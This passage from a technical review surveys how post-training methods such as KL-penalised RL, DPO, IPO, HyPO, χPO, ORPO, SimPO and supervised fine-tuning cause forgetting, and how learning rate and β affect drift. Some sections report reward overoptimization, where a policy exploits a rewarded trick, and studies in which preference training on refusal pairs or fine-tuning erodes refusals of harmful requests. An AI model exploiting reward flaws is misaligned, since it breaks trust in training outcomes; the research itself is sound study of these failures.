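| GRPO with a KL penalty | 6.5 | 6.5 | Not reported |
| CPO | 11.5 | 2.4 | 1.8 |

The results contradict the idea that reinforcement learning is immune to forgetting, but support the finding that it causes less forgetting than SFT. GRPO caused about half as much as SFT. The 4B model also kept more of its general abilities with GRPO. Its average on a set of other benchmarks fell from 59.5 to 44.9 with SFT, but only to 53.1 with GRPO.

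Luo and colleagues also write that the KL penalty fails to reduce forgetting, but their results are more mixed. The penalty cut the losses in accuracy by about 40%, but the models also learned less with it, so they had less to lose. With the penalty, final accuracy was higher for the 4B model (52.2% against 48.5%) and lower for the 2B model (42.3% against 44.3%). Luo and colleagues also say that Shenfeld and colleagues partly credit the penalty for the advantage of reinforcement learning, although the language-model and robot runs in that study didn't use a KL penalty.

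Their explanation for the forgetting is that the penalty measures distance on the wrong prompts. For a reward between 0 and 1, they prove that the expected reward on an old task can change by at most

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}_{\text{old}}}$$

where KL_old is the forward KL per answer from the policy before the new training to the policy after it, averaged over the old task's prompts. If KL_old is 0.02 nats, the model can lose at most 10 points of accuracy. From 2 nats upwards, the bound allows it to lose everything. Closeness does preserve an ability, then, if the distance is small and the prompts are ones that call for that ability. KL on the new task can only stand in for this quantity, and how well it does so depends on how similar the tasks are.

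A trainer may no longer have the old prompts. CPO, proposed by Luo and colleagues, instead finds the weights that moved most during earlier tasks and penalises further movement in them. This explicitly constrains the model's weights rather than its answers. In the 4B model, final accuracy rose from 55.9% with GSPO to 67.3% with CPO. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights gave only 56.2%, so the choice of weights mattered.

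### How SFT damages old behaviour

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) studies forgetting in a model simple enough for exact proofs. The policy produces an old behaviour with probability w and a new one with probability 1 − w. It already represents both perfectly, so only w can change. The paper's forward and reverse KL compare the policy with a training target, not with the reference model.

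SFT on new data minimises the forward KL from the new behaviour to the policy. If the two behaviours do not overlap, this divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{new}} \,\|\, \pi) = -\ln(1 - w)$$

It is 1.39 nats at w = 0.75 and 0.11 nats at w = 0.1, and it reaches zero only at w = 0. SFT therefore removes the old behaviour entirely, although keeping it would not have made the new one less accurate. The same happens when the behaviours overlap.

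One analysis models reinforcement learning as minimising the reverse KL from the policy to a target that mixes the old and new behaviours. At the optimum, the policy has the same share of old behaviour as the target. If the policy represents the old behaviour as a separate bell curve, training on the new behaviour hardly disturbs it. The disturbance shrinks roughly as exp(−δ²/8), where δ is the distance between the two behaviours in standard deviations. This factor is about 0.14 at δ = 4 and 0.0003 at δ = 8.

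The comparison with SFT favours reinforcement learning from the outset, because only the reinforcement learning target includes the old behaviour. A KL penalty can supply such a target, but the experiments without a penalty had no such target. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan also analyse an on-policy method that maximises reward with no anchor, and its optimum is again w = 0 if the new behaviour earns more reward. Even with an anchor, the old behaviour can disappear if the two behaviours overlap and the anchor is too weak. In this model, the target protects the old behaviour, and on-policy sampling alone is not enough.

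This does not explain why reinforcement learning without a penalty caused so little forgetting in the experiments. One difference is that the mixture model has no prompts, so the old and new behaviours compete for the same probability. In a language model, chemistry answers and code follow different prompts, so they do not compete in this way. Training on chemistry reduces coding ability only because both tasks use the same weights.

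*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) shows how shared weights can cause this even when every training answer is correct. "4", "four" and "The answer is 4" mean the same thing, but a teacher may use one of them most often. The paper models this with a linear classifier that scores every possible wording of two meanings and outputs the highest-scoring one. SFT raises the score of the teacher's usual wording on the new prompts, and because the weights are shared, that wording's score changes on old prompts too. On a borderline old prompt, it can then score highest even though its meaning is wrong.

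The reward in reinforcement learning depends only on meaning, so if the classifier starts with no preference between wordings, exact policy-gradient updates never create one. Liang and colleagues prove that, after the classifier has learned one task perfectly, brief SFT on a second task causes errors on both, while reinforcement learning causes none. The proof requires that the new prompts are not centred on zero and that the teacher's preference is stronger for one meaning than for the other. It also assumes that each update is averaged over all prompts, which removes sampling noise.

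Real language models start out preferring some wordings to others. Reinforcement learning avoids copying a teacher's style, but it can exaggerate the style the model already has. In the three-answer example, B and C were equally correct, but B was four times as likely as C at the start, and training with the ordinary gradient raised that ratio to about 30 to 1.

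## Direct preference optimisation and its variants

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) starts from the same KL-penalised objective as RLHF but trains on a fixed set of answers, as SFT does, so the trainer never measures how far the model's own answers have moved. Anything that keeps the model close to its reference has to act through the probabilities of the answers in the dataset.

### From the penalised optimum to the loss

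Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, derive the loss in a few steps. The best policy under a KL penalty is the reference model multiplied by exp(r/β) and divided by Z. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

The optimal policy therefore determines the reward, up to a constant for each prompt. The derivation also needs a model of how annotators choose. The Bradley–Terry model, which RLHF uses to train reward models, assumes that an annotator prefers answer y_w to answer y_l with probability σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The subtraction cancels β ln Z, the term that no trainer could compute. DPO then replaces π\* with the policy in training and maximises the probability of the annotators' choices. The loss for one pair is

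$$-\ln \sigma(\beta m), \qquad m = \ln\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_l \mid x)} - \ln\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

The margin m is the policy's log-odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one, minus the reference model's. It starts at zero if the policy is initialised as a copy of the reference. Each update pushes m up with a strength proportional to βσ(−βm), which shrinks as m grows.

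The DPO loss includes the reference model but does not penalise moving away from it. The loss keeps falling as the trained model's odds of producing the preferred response over the rejected one rise further above the reference model's, so DPO's constraint is implicit by the definition used here.

### What the comparisons leave open

Suppose the dataset for the three-answer example contains only comparisons of A with B, and annotators prefer A. These two trained policies have the same loss:

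| | A | B | C | Odds of A over B | DPO loss at β = 1 | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1.25 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Policy that leaves C alone | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 9 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| Policy that moves to C | 0.009 | 0.001 | 0.99 | 9 | 0.13 | 2.23 |

In 99% of cases, the second trained policy gives an answer that no annotator has judged. Changing β changes both losses by the same amount, so no value of β favours the policy closer to the starting model.

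More data would remove the ambiguity if annotators also compared B with C, and made both comparisons often enough to reveal the true preference rates. Only the penalised optimum would then fit those rates exactly. But a language model has far too many possible answers for annotators to cover them this way. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) points out that the usual claim of equivalence with RLHF requires an accurate implied reward for every possible answer. Supervised learning can at best make the average error small on answers like those in the data. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) adds that the KL constraint holds only at the optimum and does not act on the intermediate policies during training.

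### Unanimous labels and IPO

DPO can also move the model too far on the answers it does compare. If 80% of annotators prefer A to B, the loss is lowest where σ(βm) = 0.8, which at β = 0.1 means a margin of 13.9 nats. If all of them prefer A, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, at any β. Preference datasets often contain a single label per pair, so almost every pair enters the loss as if annotators were unanimous.

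According to *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), Azar and colleagues identified this problem in 2023. They noted that a separately trained reward model acts as a regulariser, and that DPO loses this protection by removing it. Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), maximises the probability that the policy's answer beats one from a fixed opponent, minus τ times the reverse KL. A probability cannot exceed 1, so unanimous labels no longer imply an infinite reward. The resulting loss for a pair is

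$$\left(m - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

It charges for overshooting the target margin as well as for falling short of it. With many labels per pair, the two methods settle at these margins:

| Share of labels favouring A | DPO, β = 0.1 | IPO, τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 nats | 1.0 nats |
| 80% | 13.9 nats | 3.0 nats |
| 99% | 46 nats | 4.9 nats |
| 100% | No limit | 5.0 nats |

*Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes a small synthetic experiment in which DPO overfitted and IPO did not. But IPO still constrains only the odds, so the two trained policies in the earlier table have the same IPO loss because both have odds of 9 to 1. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes the general point that neither loss keeps an answer's probability near its reference value, so many policies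 are optimal and the KL term in the original objective has no effect on the choice between them.

### Coverage and fresh samples

Song and colleagues show that when the reference model doesn't cover every answer, a DPO policy can end up infinitely far from it in reverse KL, even if the policy's implied reward is nearly correct on the preference data. They assume that the preference pairs come from the reference model. Their proof uses three answers, of which the reference model gives only two. Suppose the DPO policy's implied reward is too low by 0.01 on both of those. At β = 0.1, each has exp(−0.1), or about 90%, of the probability it should have. The remaining 10% or so can go to the third answer, which makes the reverse KL infinite. The same construction works for IPO.

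A real language model gives every answer some probability, so the KL divergence from the starting model stays finite. But long answers can have probabilities as small as e^(−300), and moving a tenth of the probability to such answers would add nearly 30 nats to the divergence.

When the learned reward in RLHF lies between −R and R, Song and colleagues put the optimal policy's KL divergence from the reference model at no more than 2R/β nats. RLHF therefore needs good coverage only for policies within that distance, whereas DPO needs it for every policy the model could represent. They warn that a policy with a modest KL can still make individual answers exponentially more likely than the reference model does.

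Hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO) adds an explicit KL constraint that DPO lacks. At each step, the trainer computes the DPO loss on a batch of preference pairs, then samples new answers from the current policy and adds λ times a reverse KL penalty on them. These answers need no labels or reward model. The penalty has the same gradient as the k2 estimator used as a loss term.

Song and colleagues tested both methods on summaries of Reddit posts with two Pythia models:

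| | Share of summaries preferred by GPT-4 | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4B, DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 nats |
| 1.4B, HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 nats |
| 2.8B, DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 nats |
| 2.8B, HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 nats |

The summaries had at most 53 tokens, so the DPO models had moved by at least 0.8 and 1.3 nats per token after one pass over the data. HyPO reduced the distance by 40% and 29% and also improved the summaries, although its win rates remained below those of PPO. Over five passes, DPO moved the larger model further from its starting point, and HyPO limited this further movement too.

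In general chat tests of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, DPO lowered the score on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions, from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it nearly unchanged at 8.09. Both raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 25.3%, DPO to 30.9% and HyPO to 32.2%. In these tests, HyPO's penalty for moving away from the starting model did not reduce quality compared with DPO.

### When the preferred answer becomes rarer

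A policy like the one that moves to C can arise in a neural network because the answers share weights, so the preferred answer can lose probability along with the rejected one. Researchers call this likelihood displacement. It would not happen in a table with a separate score for each answer. There, DPO would raise A's score and lower B's by the same amount, reaching odds of 9 to 1 for A over B at probabilities of 0.84 for A, 0.09 for B and 0.06 for C.

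Suppose A and B are both refusals of a harmful request and C is compliance. The network has one adjustable weight, for refusing in general, which counts once towards A's score, twice towards B's and not at all towards C's. Training can favour A over B only by lowering that weight. When the odds of A over B reach 9 to 1, the probabilities of A, B and C are 0.39, 0.04 and 0.56. The DPO loss has fallen to 0.13, as intended, but the share of refusals has dropped from 90% to 44%.

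*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) reports this effect in two moderately safe models trained on preferences meant only to make them refuse. For over 70% of the prompts, both answers in the pair were refusals. Refusal rates on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with similar drops on the test prompts. In a simpler experiment, where the preferred answer was "No" and the rejected one "Never", the probability of "Yes" rose sharply.

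The usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness cannot explain these results, because none of the data rewarded helpfulness. Compliance became much more common, but the DPO loss did not reflect this because it depends only on the relative odds of two refusals. A constraint on the model's own answers would have reflected the change.

Song and colleagues view falling probabilities more favourably. If neither answer in a pair is good, a model should make both less likely and shift probability to a better one. They show that a model with suitable shared features can do this even when the best answer never appears in the data. Without those features, DPO can promote bad answers. Whether displacement helps therefore depends on how the network shares features between answers, which the developer does not specify and the loss does not measure.

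### Holding on to the preferred answer

One direct remedy is to add an SFT term, −λ ln π(y_w), to the loss, which penalises giving the preferred answer a low probability. At λ = 1, this term is 4.71 for the policy that shifts probability to C and 0.21 for the one that doesn't. However, it pulls the model towards the dataset's preferred answers, which may be far from what the reference model would write.

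Some methods instead apply the likelihood term to answers sampled from the reference model. The average of −ln π(y) over these samples equals the forward KL plus a constant, so this version explicitly penalises distance from the reference model. It keeps answers that the reference model often gives from becoming unlikely, but does little to prevent new ones.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, prove that this combination of DPO and a likelihood term can still overoptimize, unless the set of policies the model can represent satisfies a convexity condition that language models do not meet. They argue that KL itself is too weak a measure, because its cost grows only with the logarithm of how much more likely an answer has become. The χ² divergence grows much faster:

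$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} - 1\right)^2$$

An answer whose probability rises from one in a million to one in a hundred adds about 0.09 to the reverse KL and about 100 to the χ² divergence.

Their method, χPO, uses a penalty equal to β times the KL plus half the χ² divergence. Solving for the reward as before changes one expression in the DPO loss, so that ln(π/π_ref) becomes

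$$\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

The new term limits how much a reward can multiply an answer's probability. In the earlier example, the starting model finds a rewarded trick once in a million attempts. Under a KL penalty at β = 0.05, the optimal policy used the trick 99.8% of the time. Under χPO's penalty at the same β, it would use the trick about 18 times in a million.

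Huang and colleagues prove that χPO can compete with any policy whose answers the data cover well, even if the data cover other policies poorly. They also compared it with DPO on summarisation, but Çağatan and Akgün (2025) report in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* that they could not reproduce the results. The proof is therefore currently stronger support for χPO than the experimental results.

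ORPO combines SFT and preference learning in one loss and has no reference model. Its first term is the SFT loss on the preferred answer. Its second term raises that answer's odds relative to the rejected one's, where the odds of an answer are p/(1 − p) and p is its average probability per token. In the example, these are the losses of the two policies, with every coefficient set to 1 and IPO's target margin set to 2:

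| | Policy that leaves C alone | Policy that moves to C |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| IPO | 0.0007 | 0.0007 |
| χPO | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| HyPO | 0.39 | 2.36 |
| DPO with an SFT term | 0.34 | 4.84 |
| ORPO | 0.23 | 4.82 |

ORPO separates them as clearly as DPO with an SFT term does, and for the same reason. Both keep A likely because A is the preferred answer in the dataset. If the preferred answer were C, the SFT term would pull the policy away from the reference model.

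### When the reference model disagrees with the annotators

DPO measures progress relative to the reference model, so a policy can have a low loss and still favour the rejected answer. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that this breaks the link between the two methods. They claim that DPO and RLHF optimise the same objective if and only if the RLHF optimum gives each preferred answer more probability than the rejected one. That requires

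$$\ln\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)} > -\frac{r(y_w) - r(y_l)}{\beta}$$

In a comparison of C with A, where C has a reward of 1 and A has 0, the left side is ln(0.1/0.5), or −1.61. At β = 0.5, the right side is −2 and the condition holds. At β = 1, the right side is −1 and the condition fails, because the RLHF optimum still produces A 43% of the time and C only 23%.

The "only if" part of this claim is too strong, because the derivation of DPO never uses the condition. With rewards of 1 for C and 0 for A, annotators in the Bradley–Terry model choose C 73% of the time. Given unlimited labels at that rate and β = 1, DPO's loss is lowest at a margin of 1, which multiplies the reference odds of C over A by 2.72, from 0.2 to 0.54. The RLHF optimum has the same odds, 0.23 to 0.43. Both methods leave A more likely than C, even though annotators prefer C, because both keep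 the policy close to the reference model. Yang and colleagues are right that a falling DPO loss does not show that the policy has come to match the annotators' preferences, and they propose extra constraints to ensure that match.

*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes how DPO's update can weaken while the policy still favours the rejected answer. Suppose β is 1, the reference model's log-odds for the preferred answer are −3, and training has raised the policy's to −1. The policy still favours the rejected answer, but its margin over the reference is already 2, so the update has only 12% of its maximum strength. With a loss based on the policy's own odds, the update would still have 73%. Reference models often favour the rejected answer. On UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 64,000 instructions with scored answers, even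 one already trained on preferences did so in about 45% of pairs.

Hybrid-DPO treats the reference model as neutral on pairs where it favours the rejected answer, and otherwise leaves DPO unchanged. Its scores on chat benchmarks were on average 41.2% higher than DPO's. The change removes the reference model's restraint where that model conflicts with the data, which is useful if the data are right. But if a carelessly built dataset favours compliance where the model would refuse, the change makes training push harder against those refusals.

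### What β does in practice

In RLHF, β sets the strength of a penalty on the policy's measured distance from the reference model, so raising it halfway through a run moves the policy back towards that model. In DPO, β scales the margin inside the loss, which determines how soon the push to widen a pair's margin weakens. That push falls to half its initial strength at a margin of 11 nats when β is 0.1, and at 110 nats when β is 0.01. If a pair's labels all agree, raising β during training would not reduce its margin, because the loss on that pair always pushes the margin wider. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) writes IPO's penalty as the KL divided by β, so a larger β there means a weaker constraint.

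Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, varied β while training two 7-billion-parameter models on UltraFeedback. Earlier recipes for the same models had used 0.1. The table shows the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and the share of held-out pairs in which the policy gave the preferred answer more probability:

| β | Mistral, win rate | Mistral, correct order | Tulu 2, win rate | Tulu 2, correct order |
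|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.6% | 43.5% | 8.5% | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 14.0% | 49.5% | 9.4% | 46.2% |
| 0.05 | 13.3% | 51.3% | 10.0% | 48.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.1% | 54.4% | 10.5% | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 16.3% | 60.5% | 7.9% | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.4% | 70.4% | Degenerate output | 68.0% |

Lowering β let the policies reverse more of the reference model's rankings, and the answers improved up to a point. When β was lowered further, the answers quickly got worse even as the rankings became more accurate. The β that worked best for Mistral was already low enough to harm Tulu 2's answers.

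The changes were concentrated in a few tokens. At low β, some tokens' log-probabilities fell by roughly 10, and a drop of 10 makes a token about 22,000 times less likely. Among common tokens, the end-of-answer marker had the largest drop, so answers became longer. A constraint on whole answers does not prevent such large changes to a few tokens, and DPO does not reliably enforce even the whole-answer constraint.

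In later results, the best value of β varied with the model. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, also found that a smaller β gave better answers with a Mistral model that had received only SFT, despite a higher KL. With Llama 3 Instruct, a large value such as 10 worked better. They suggest that staying strictly close to the reference model is less useful when that model is weak.

The reference model need not be the starting model either. Liu, Liu and Cohan raised Mistral's win rate to 20.3% by replacing the reference with a stronger model built on the same base, with β at 1. With the same reference, Tulu 2 produced degenerate output at β = 0.1 and below. A low margin in such a run means that the trained model's odds are close to the other model's, so β is an even weaker guide to the distance from the starting model.

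### Training without a reference model

SimPO, which appeared earlier as an off-policy baseline, scores an answer by its average log-probability per token and asks for a fixed gap γ between the two answers:

$$-\ln\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\ln\pi(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\ln\pi(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

Here |y| is the number of tokens in an answer. The loss continues to fall beyond the gap, so the gap is not an upper limit. A Mistral model trained without this division by length wrote long, repetitive text, and its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 11.9% instead of 21.5%.

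Meng and colleagues compared SimPO with the other methods in four settings, tuning each method's parameters. In the Instruct settings, the starting model itself had written the answers in the preference data. These are the length-controlled win rates:

| | Mistral Base | Mistral Instruct | Llama 3 Base | Llama 3 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 8.4% | 17.1% | 6.2% | 26.0% |
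| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% | 18.2% | 40.3% |
| IPO | 11.8% | 20.3% | 14.4% | 35.6% |
| ORPO | 14.7% | 24.5% | 12.2% | 28.5% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% | 22.0% | 44.7% |

IPO limits the margin more firmly than DPO but did not produce better answers, and SimPO, which has no reference model, did best. But when Liu, Liu and Cohan removed the reference model from DPO without adding SimPO's length normalisation or target gap, Mistral's win rate was 12.8%, against 16.3% for well-tuned DPO, and its answers were about twice as long. SimPO's success therefore does not come from removing the reference model.

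Meng and colleagues also measured the KL divergence between the SimPO-trained model and its starting model and found it "reasonably small". Raising β reduced the divergence, though less than it did for DPO. They attribute the low KL to a small learning rate, varied preference data and the ability of large models to learn without forgetting, all of which are implicit constraints.

However, the SimPO paper measured the KL on preferred answers from a held-out set rather than on the trained model's own answers, so the figure could miss a shift like the one to C, where the model mostly writes answers that are not in the dataset. The paper reports no collapse with proper tuning but cautions that, without explicit regularisation, SimPO could in principle reach a low loss while the model's output degenerates.

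Çağatan and Akgün tested reinforcement learning with the objective behind SimPO. The derivation that links DPO to a KL penalty also links reference-free training to an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for spreading its probability over many answers. The optimal policy gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(r/α), where r is the reward and α is the size of the bonus. With a reward of 1 for C, 0 for A and B, and α = 1, the probabilities of A, B and C are 0.21, 0.21 and 0.58. A and B are now equally likely, so the reference model's 5-to-4 preference between them is lost. SimPO's length normalisation and target gap do not follow from this derivation, and its designers added them because they worked.

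The experiments trained Pythia models of three sizes on the Reddit summaries, with a learned reward model and either a KL penalty or an entropy bonus:

| Constraint and learning rate | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, 10⁻⁶ | Stable | Stable | Stable |
| Entropy bonus, 10⁻⁶ | Overoptimized | Overoptimized | Overoptimized |
| Entropy bonus, 10⁻⁷ | Stable | Overoptimized | Stable |

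Halving the lower learning rate did not stop the 2.8B model from collapsing at any of six entropy bonus sizes. Narrowing PPO's clipping range from 0.2 to 0.0001 did not help either. The stable runs of the 1B model did equally well with the bonus set to zero, so it was the low learning rate that had prevented collapse. A KL penalty would pull a drifting policy back toward the starting model, but an entropy bonus grows as the policy's answers become improbable, even when they are nonsense, so it can reward the drift.

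SimPO also depended on the learning rate offline, when Çağatan and Akgün trained the 1B model with it on the same task. At 10⁻⁶, a rate that suits DPO, SimPO overoptimized at every target gap they tried, and more so at larger gaps. It worked well at 2 × 10⁻⁷. They also found that the reference model's log-odds in DPO training stayed within a fairly narrow range, much like a fixed gap. They conclude that a reference model is neither necessary nor sufficient for stable offline training, and that stability depends jointly on the learning rate, the target gap and the model's capacity.

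The evidence for the learning rate is the strongest of the three. In the reinforcement learning runs, stability did not consistently rise or fall with capacity. The middle-sized model was the least stable, and each configuration ran only once. In the offline comparison, DPO tolerated a learning rate five times as high as the one at which SimPO worked, which gives it one practical advantage. Without a reference model, the same preference data produced either a useful model or a broken one depending on the learning rate, which is not part of the loss.

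## Learning rate and training length in supervised fine-tuning

The standard loss in supervised fine-tuning is lowest when the model reproduces the training data exactly. It has no term for the starting model, which therefore matters only as the point where training begins. How much of the starting model's behaviour remains depends on the size and number of training steps and on which weights they can change.

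In the three-answer example, SFT on C alone moves the policy towards always answering C, which is 2.30 nats from the reference model in reverse KL. If training stops when the probability of C reaches 0.5, the policy is only 0.51 nats away. When the policy is a table of probabilities and the steps are small, halving the learning rate doubles the number of steps, but the policy passes through the same points, so the training loss alone determines how far it has moved. But in a neural network, two runs can reach the same training loss and produce very different models.

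### Why larger steps forget more at the same loss

In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four models of about 1 billion parameters on a dataset of assistant dialogues. They used a range of learning rates and continued each run until the model overfitted. At any given training loss, models trained at higher learning rates scored lower on six tests of general ability.

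To find out what had changed inside the models, the researchers compared activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. They identified the directions in which activations vary most in the starting model and in the fine-tuned one, then averaged the angles between the two sets of directions. This average is zero for identical models. At equal training loss, models trained with higher learning rates had larger average angles. Most of the difference arose in the first steps of training, while the losses were still similar.

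Their explanation is based on the first 100 updates of one model. For each update, they measured the loss and the rotation at points on the straight line between the old weights and the new ones. On average the loss was convex along this line, falling steeply at first and then levelling off, while the rotation grew roughly in proportion to the distance. Doubling a step therefore roughly doubles the rotation but less than doubles the improvement in the loss.

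Suppose a small step lowers the loss by 0.10 and rotates the features by 1 degree, while a step four times as long lowers the loss by 0.25 and rotates them by 4 degrees. Lowering the loss by 1.0 then takes ten small steps, which rotate the features by 10 degrees in total, or four large steps, which rotate them by 16 degrees. These totals assume that the rotations add up instead of partly cancelling. That assumption is consistent with the measured angles but does not follow from convexity.

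Rofin and colleagues reproduced the effect in a diagonal linear network, which makes predictions from 100 features and stores each feature's weight as the product of two trainable numbers. The network started with weights on one set of features, and the new task needed a different set that partly overlapped with it. There were fewer training examples than features, so many combinations of weights fitted the new data perfectly, and the learning rate determined which one the network reached. The network reached the same near-zero loss with small and large learning rates, but with a large one it moved further from its original weights and lost much of the weight on features that only the old task used.

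These experiments compare models by training loss rather than by performance on new examples of the task, so they do not show how much useful learning a model misses with a small learning rate.

### The same rate can be safe for one model and not for another

Whether a step is large depends on how sharply the loss curves around the starting weights. The greatest curvature in any direction is called the sharpness, and plain gradient descent with learning rate η becomes unstable when the sharpness exceeds 2/η. Rofin and colleagues kept the fine-tuning learning rate fixed and started from earlier or later checkpoints of the same pretraining run. The later checkpoints were sharper, and starting from them had the same effect as raising the learning rate.

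Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, which lets the model settle in sharper regions. In SmolLM3, an open 3-billion-parameter model, sharpness, feature rotation and forgetting all rose abruptly when the pretraining rate fell. Rofin and colleagues note that this is a correlation. *Pre-Training LLM Without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Yano and colleagues, 2026) also reports that lowering the rate led to sharper models, and that models pretrained without lowering it adapted better.

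Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, changed the sharpness deliberately. They start from an approximation for small changes to a fully pretrained model:

$$\text{forgetting} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\Delta\|^2\,\kappa$$

Here forgetting is the increase in the pretraining loss, Δ is the change in the weights, and κ is the curvature of the pretraining loss in the direction of that change. Fine-tuning a 60-million-parameter model on code raised the pretraining loss by 0.1 if the model had been pretrained with an optimiser that seeks flat regions of the loss, compared with 0.5 after ordinary pretraining, at the same fine-tuning loss. In a 1-billion-parameter model, using this optimiser only in a late training stage reduced forgetting after mathematics training by 31%.

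A learning rate that preserves one model's abilities can damage another's, even when both are trained on the same data. A developer who switches to a newer base model therefore cannot assume the old learning rate will preserve the new model's abilities.

### Choosing settings for retention as well as gain

Developers usually choose the learning rate that gives the best score on the new task. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) show in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* how much of its existing ability a model can lose as a result. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for two epochs on chemistry questions, tool use or US bar exam questions. They varied the learning rate from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ and the batch size from 16 to 64, and ran each setting with three random seeds.

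Two of the tool-use settings show the problem most clearly:

| | Tool use | Average of six older abilities | Instruction-following | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.2% | 65.0% | 73.3% | 64.0% |
| Rate 10⁻⁵, batch size 16 | 66.3% | 63.5% | 69.9% | 61.2% |
| Rate 5 × 10⁻⁵, batch size 64 | 67.4% | 54.3% | 40.1% | 47.4% |

The higher learning rate raised the tool-use score by 1.03 points and lowered the score on older abilities by 9.27 points. The tool-use test has only 97 questions, so the gain amounts to one question. A developer who looked only at tool use would choose the model trained at the higher rate, despite its larger loss on older abilities.

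Joshi and colleagues instead selected the settings with the highest sum of the gain on the new task and the change in older abilities, now averaged over nine categories, two of them about safety. They applied the same rule to self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), an on-policy method that the next section explains. These are the results in percentage points:

| | SFT, gain | SFT, loss | SDFT, gain | SDFT, loss |
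|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Tool use | 28.5 | 2.8 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| Bar exam | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |

SFT closely matched SDFT on the first two tasks. Choosing the chemistry settings only by performance on the new task would have increased SFT's gain on that task by 2.2 points and its loss elsewhere by 7.1 points.

The bar exam is the exception, because no SFT setting combined a large gain with a small loss. With losses limited to 3 points, SFT gained 7.3 points and SDFT gained 18.5. At the settings in the table, the mathematics score fell by about 19 points under SFT and 2 under SDFT, and the instruction-following score fell by about 23 points under both. On all three tasks, SDFT could also be trained at a wider range of learning rates without severe forgetting, but it also needed a rule that took retention into account.

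Safety behaviour did not always follow average retention. On a test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's refusals), the model scored 21.5% before training. After chemistry training it scored 18.0% with SFT and 13.4% with SDFT, and after bar exam training it scored 10.7% with SFT and 11.8% with SDFT. The drop from 21.5% to 13.4% lowers a nine-part average by less than a point, so a developer who tunes for average retention can miss a large loss of safety.

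### No warning from the training run

Joshi and colleagues looked for signs of forgetting that a trainer could see without testing the old abilities. They tracked the training loss and measured the change in the weights with three norms, in absolute and relative terms. None of these measures noticeably separated the runs with catastrophic forgetting from the others.

The earlier results help explain this. Models with the same training loss can differ in how far their features have rotated, and the damage a weight change does depends on its direction as well as its size. Limiting the size of the change would therefore be an unreliable safeguard.

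A few tests can be enough to check whether a model has kept its old abilities. Most of these abilities declined together, and three tests, for general knowledge, mathematics and refusal of harmful requests, led to the same choice of settings as all nine. Joshi and colleagues chose these three tests using the chemistry runs, and the same three also worked for the other two tasks. A small set of tests could still miss an ability that declines on its own.

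### Batch size and epochs

At a fixed number of epochs, a smaller batch means more updates, but more updates do not necessarily cause more forgetting if each one is small enough. In Joshi and colleagues' runs, a batch size of 16 generally matched or beat larger batches on the new task with no additional forgetting, as long as the learning rate stayed below the level at which severe forgetting began.

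Lowering the learning rate prevents forgetting better than training for fewer epochs. In the runs with severe forgetting, the damage began early in training, and Joshi and colleagues conclude that fewer epochs would not have prevented it. This fits Rofin and colleagues' finding that high learning rates rotate features most in the first steps. Stopping early at a high rate can still leave the model with most of the damage and only part of the new skill.

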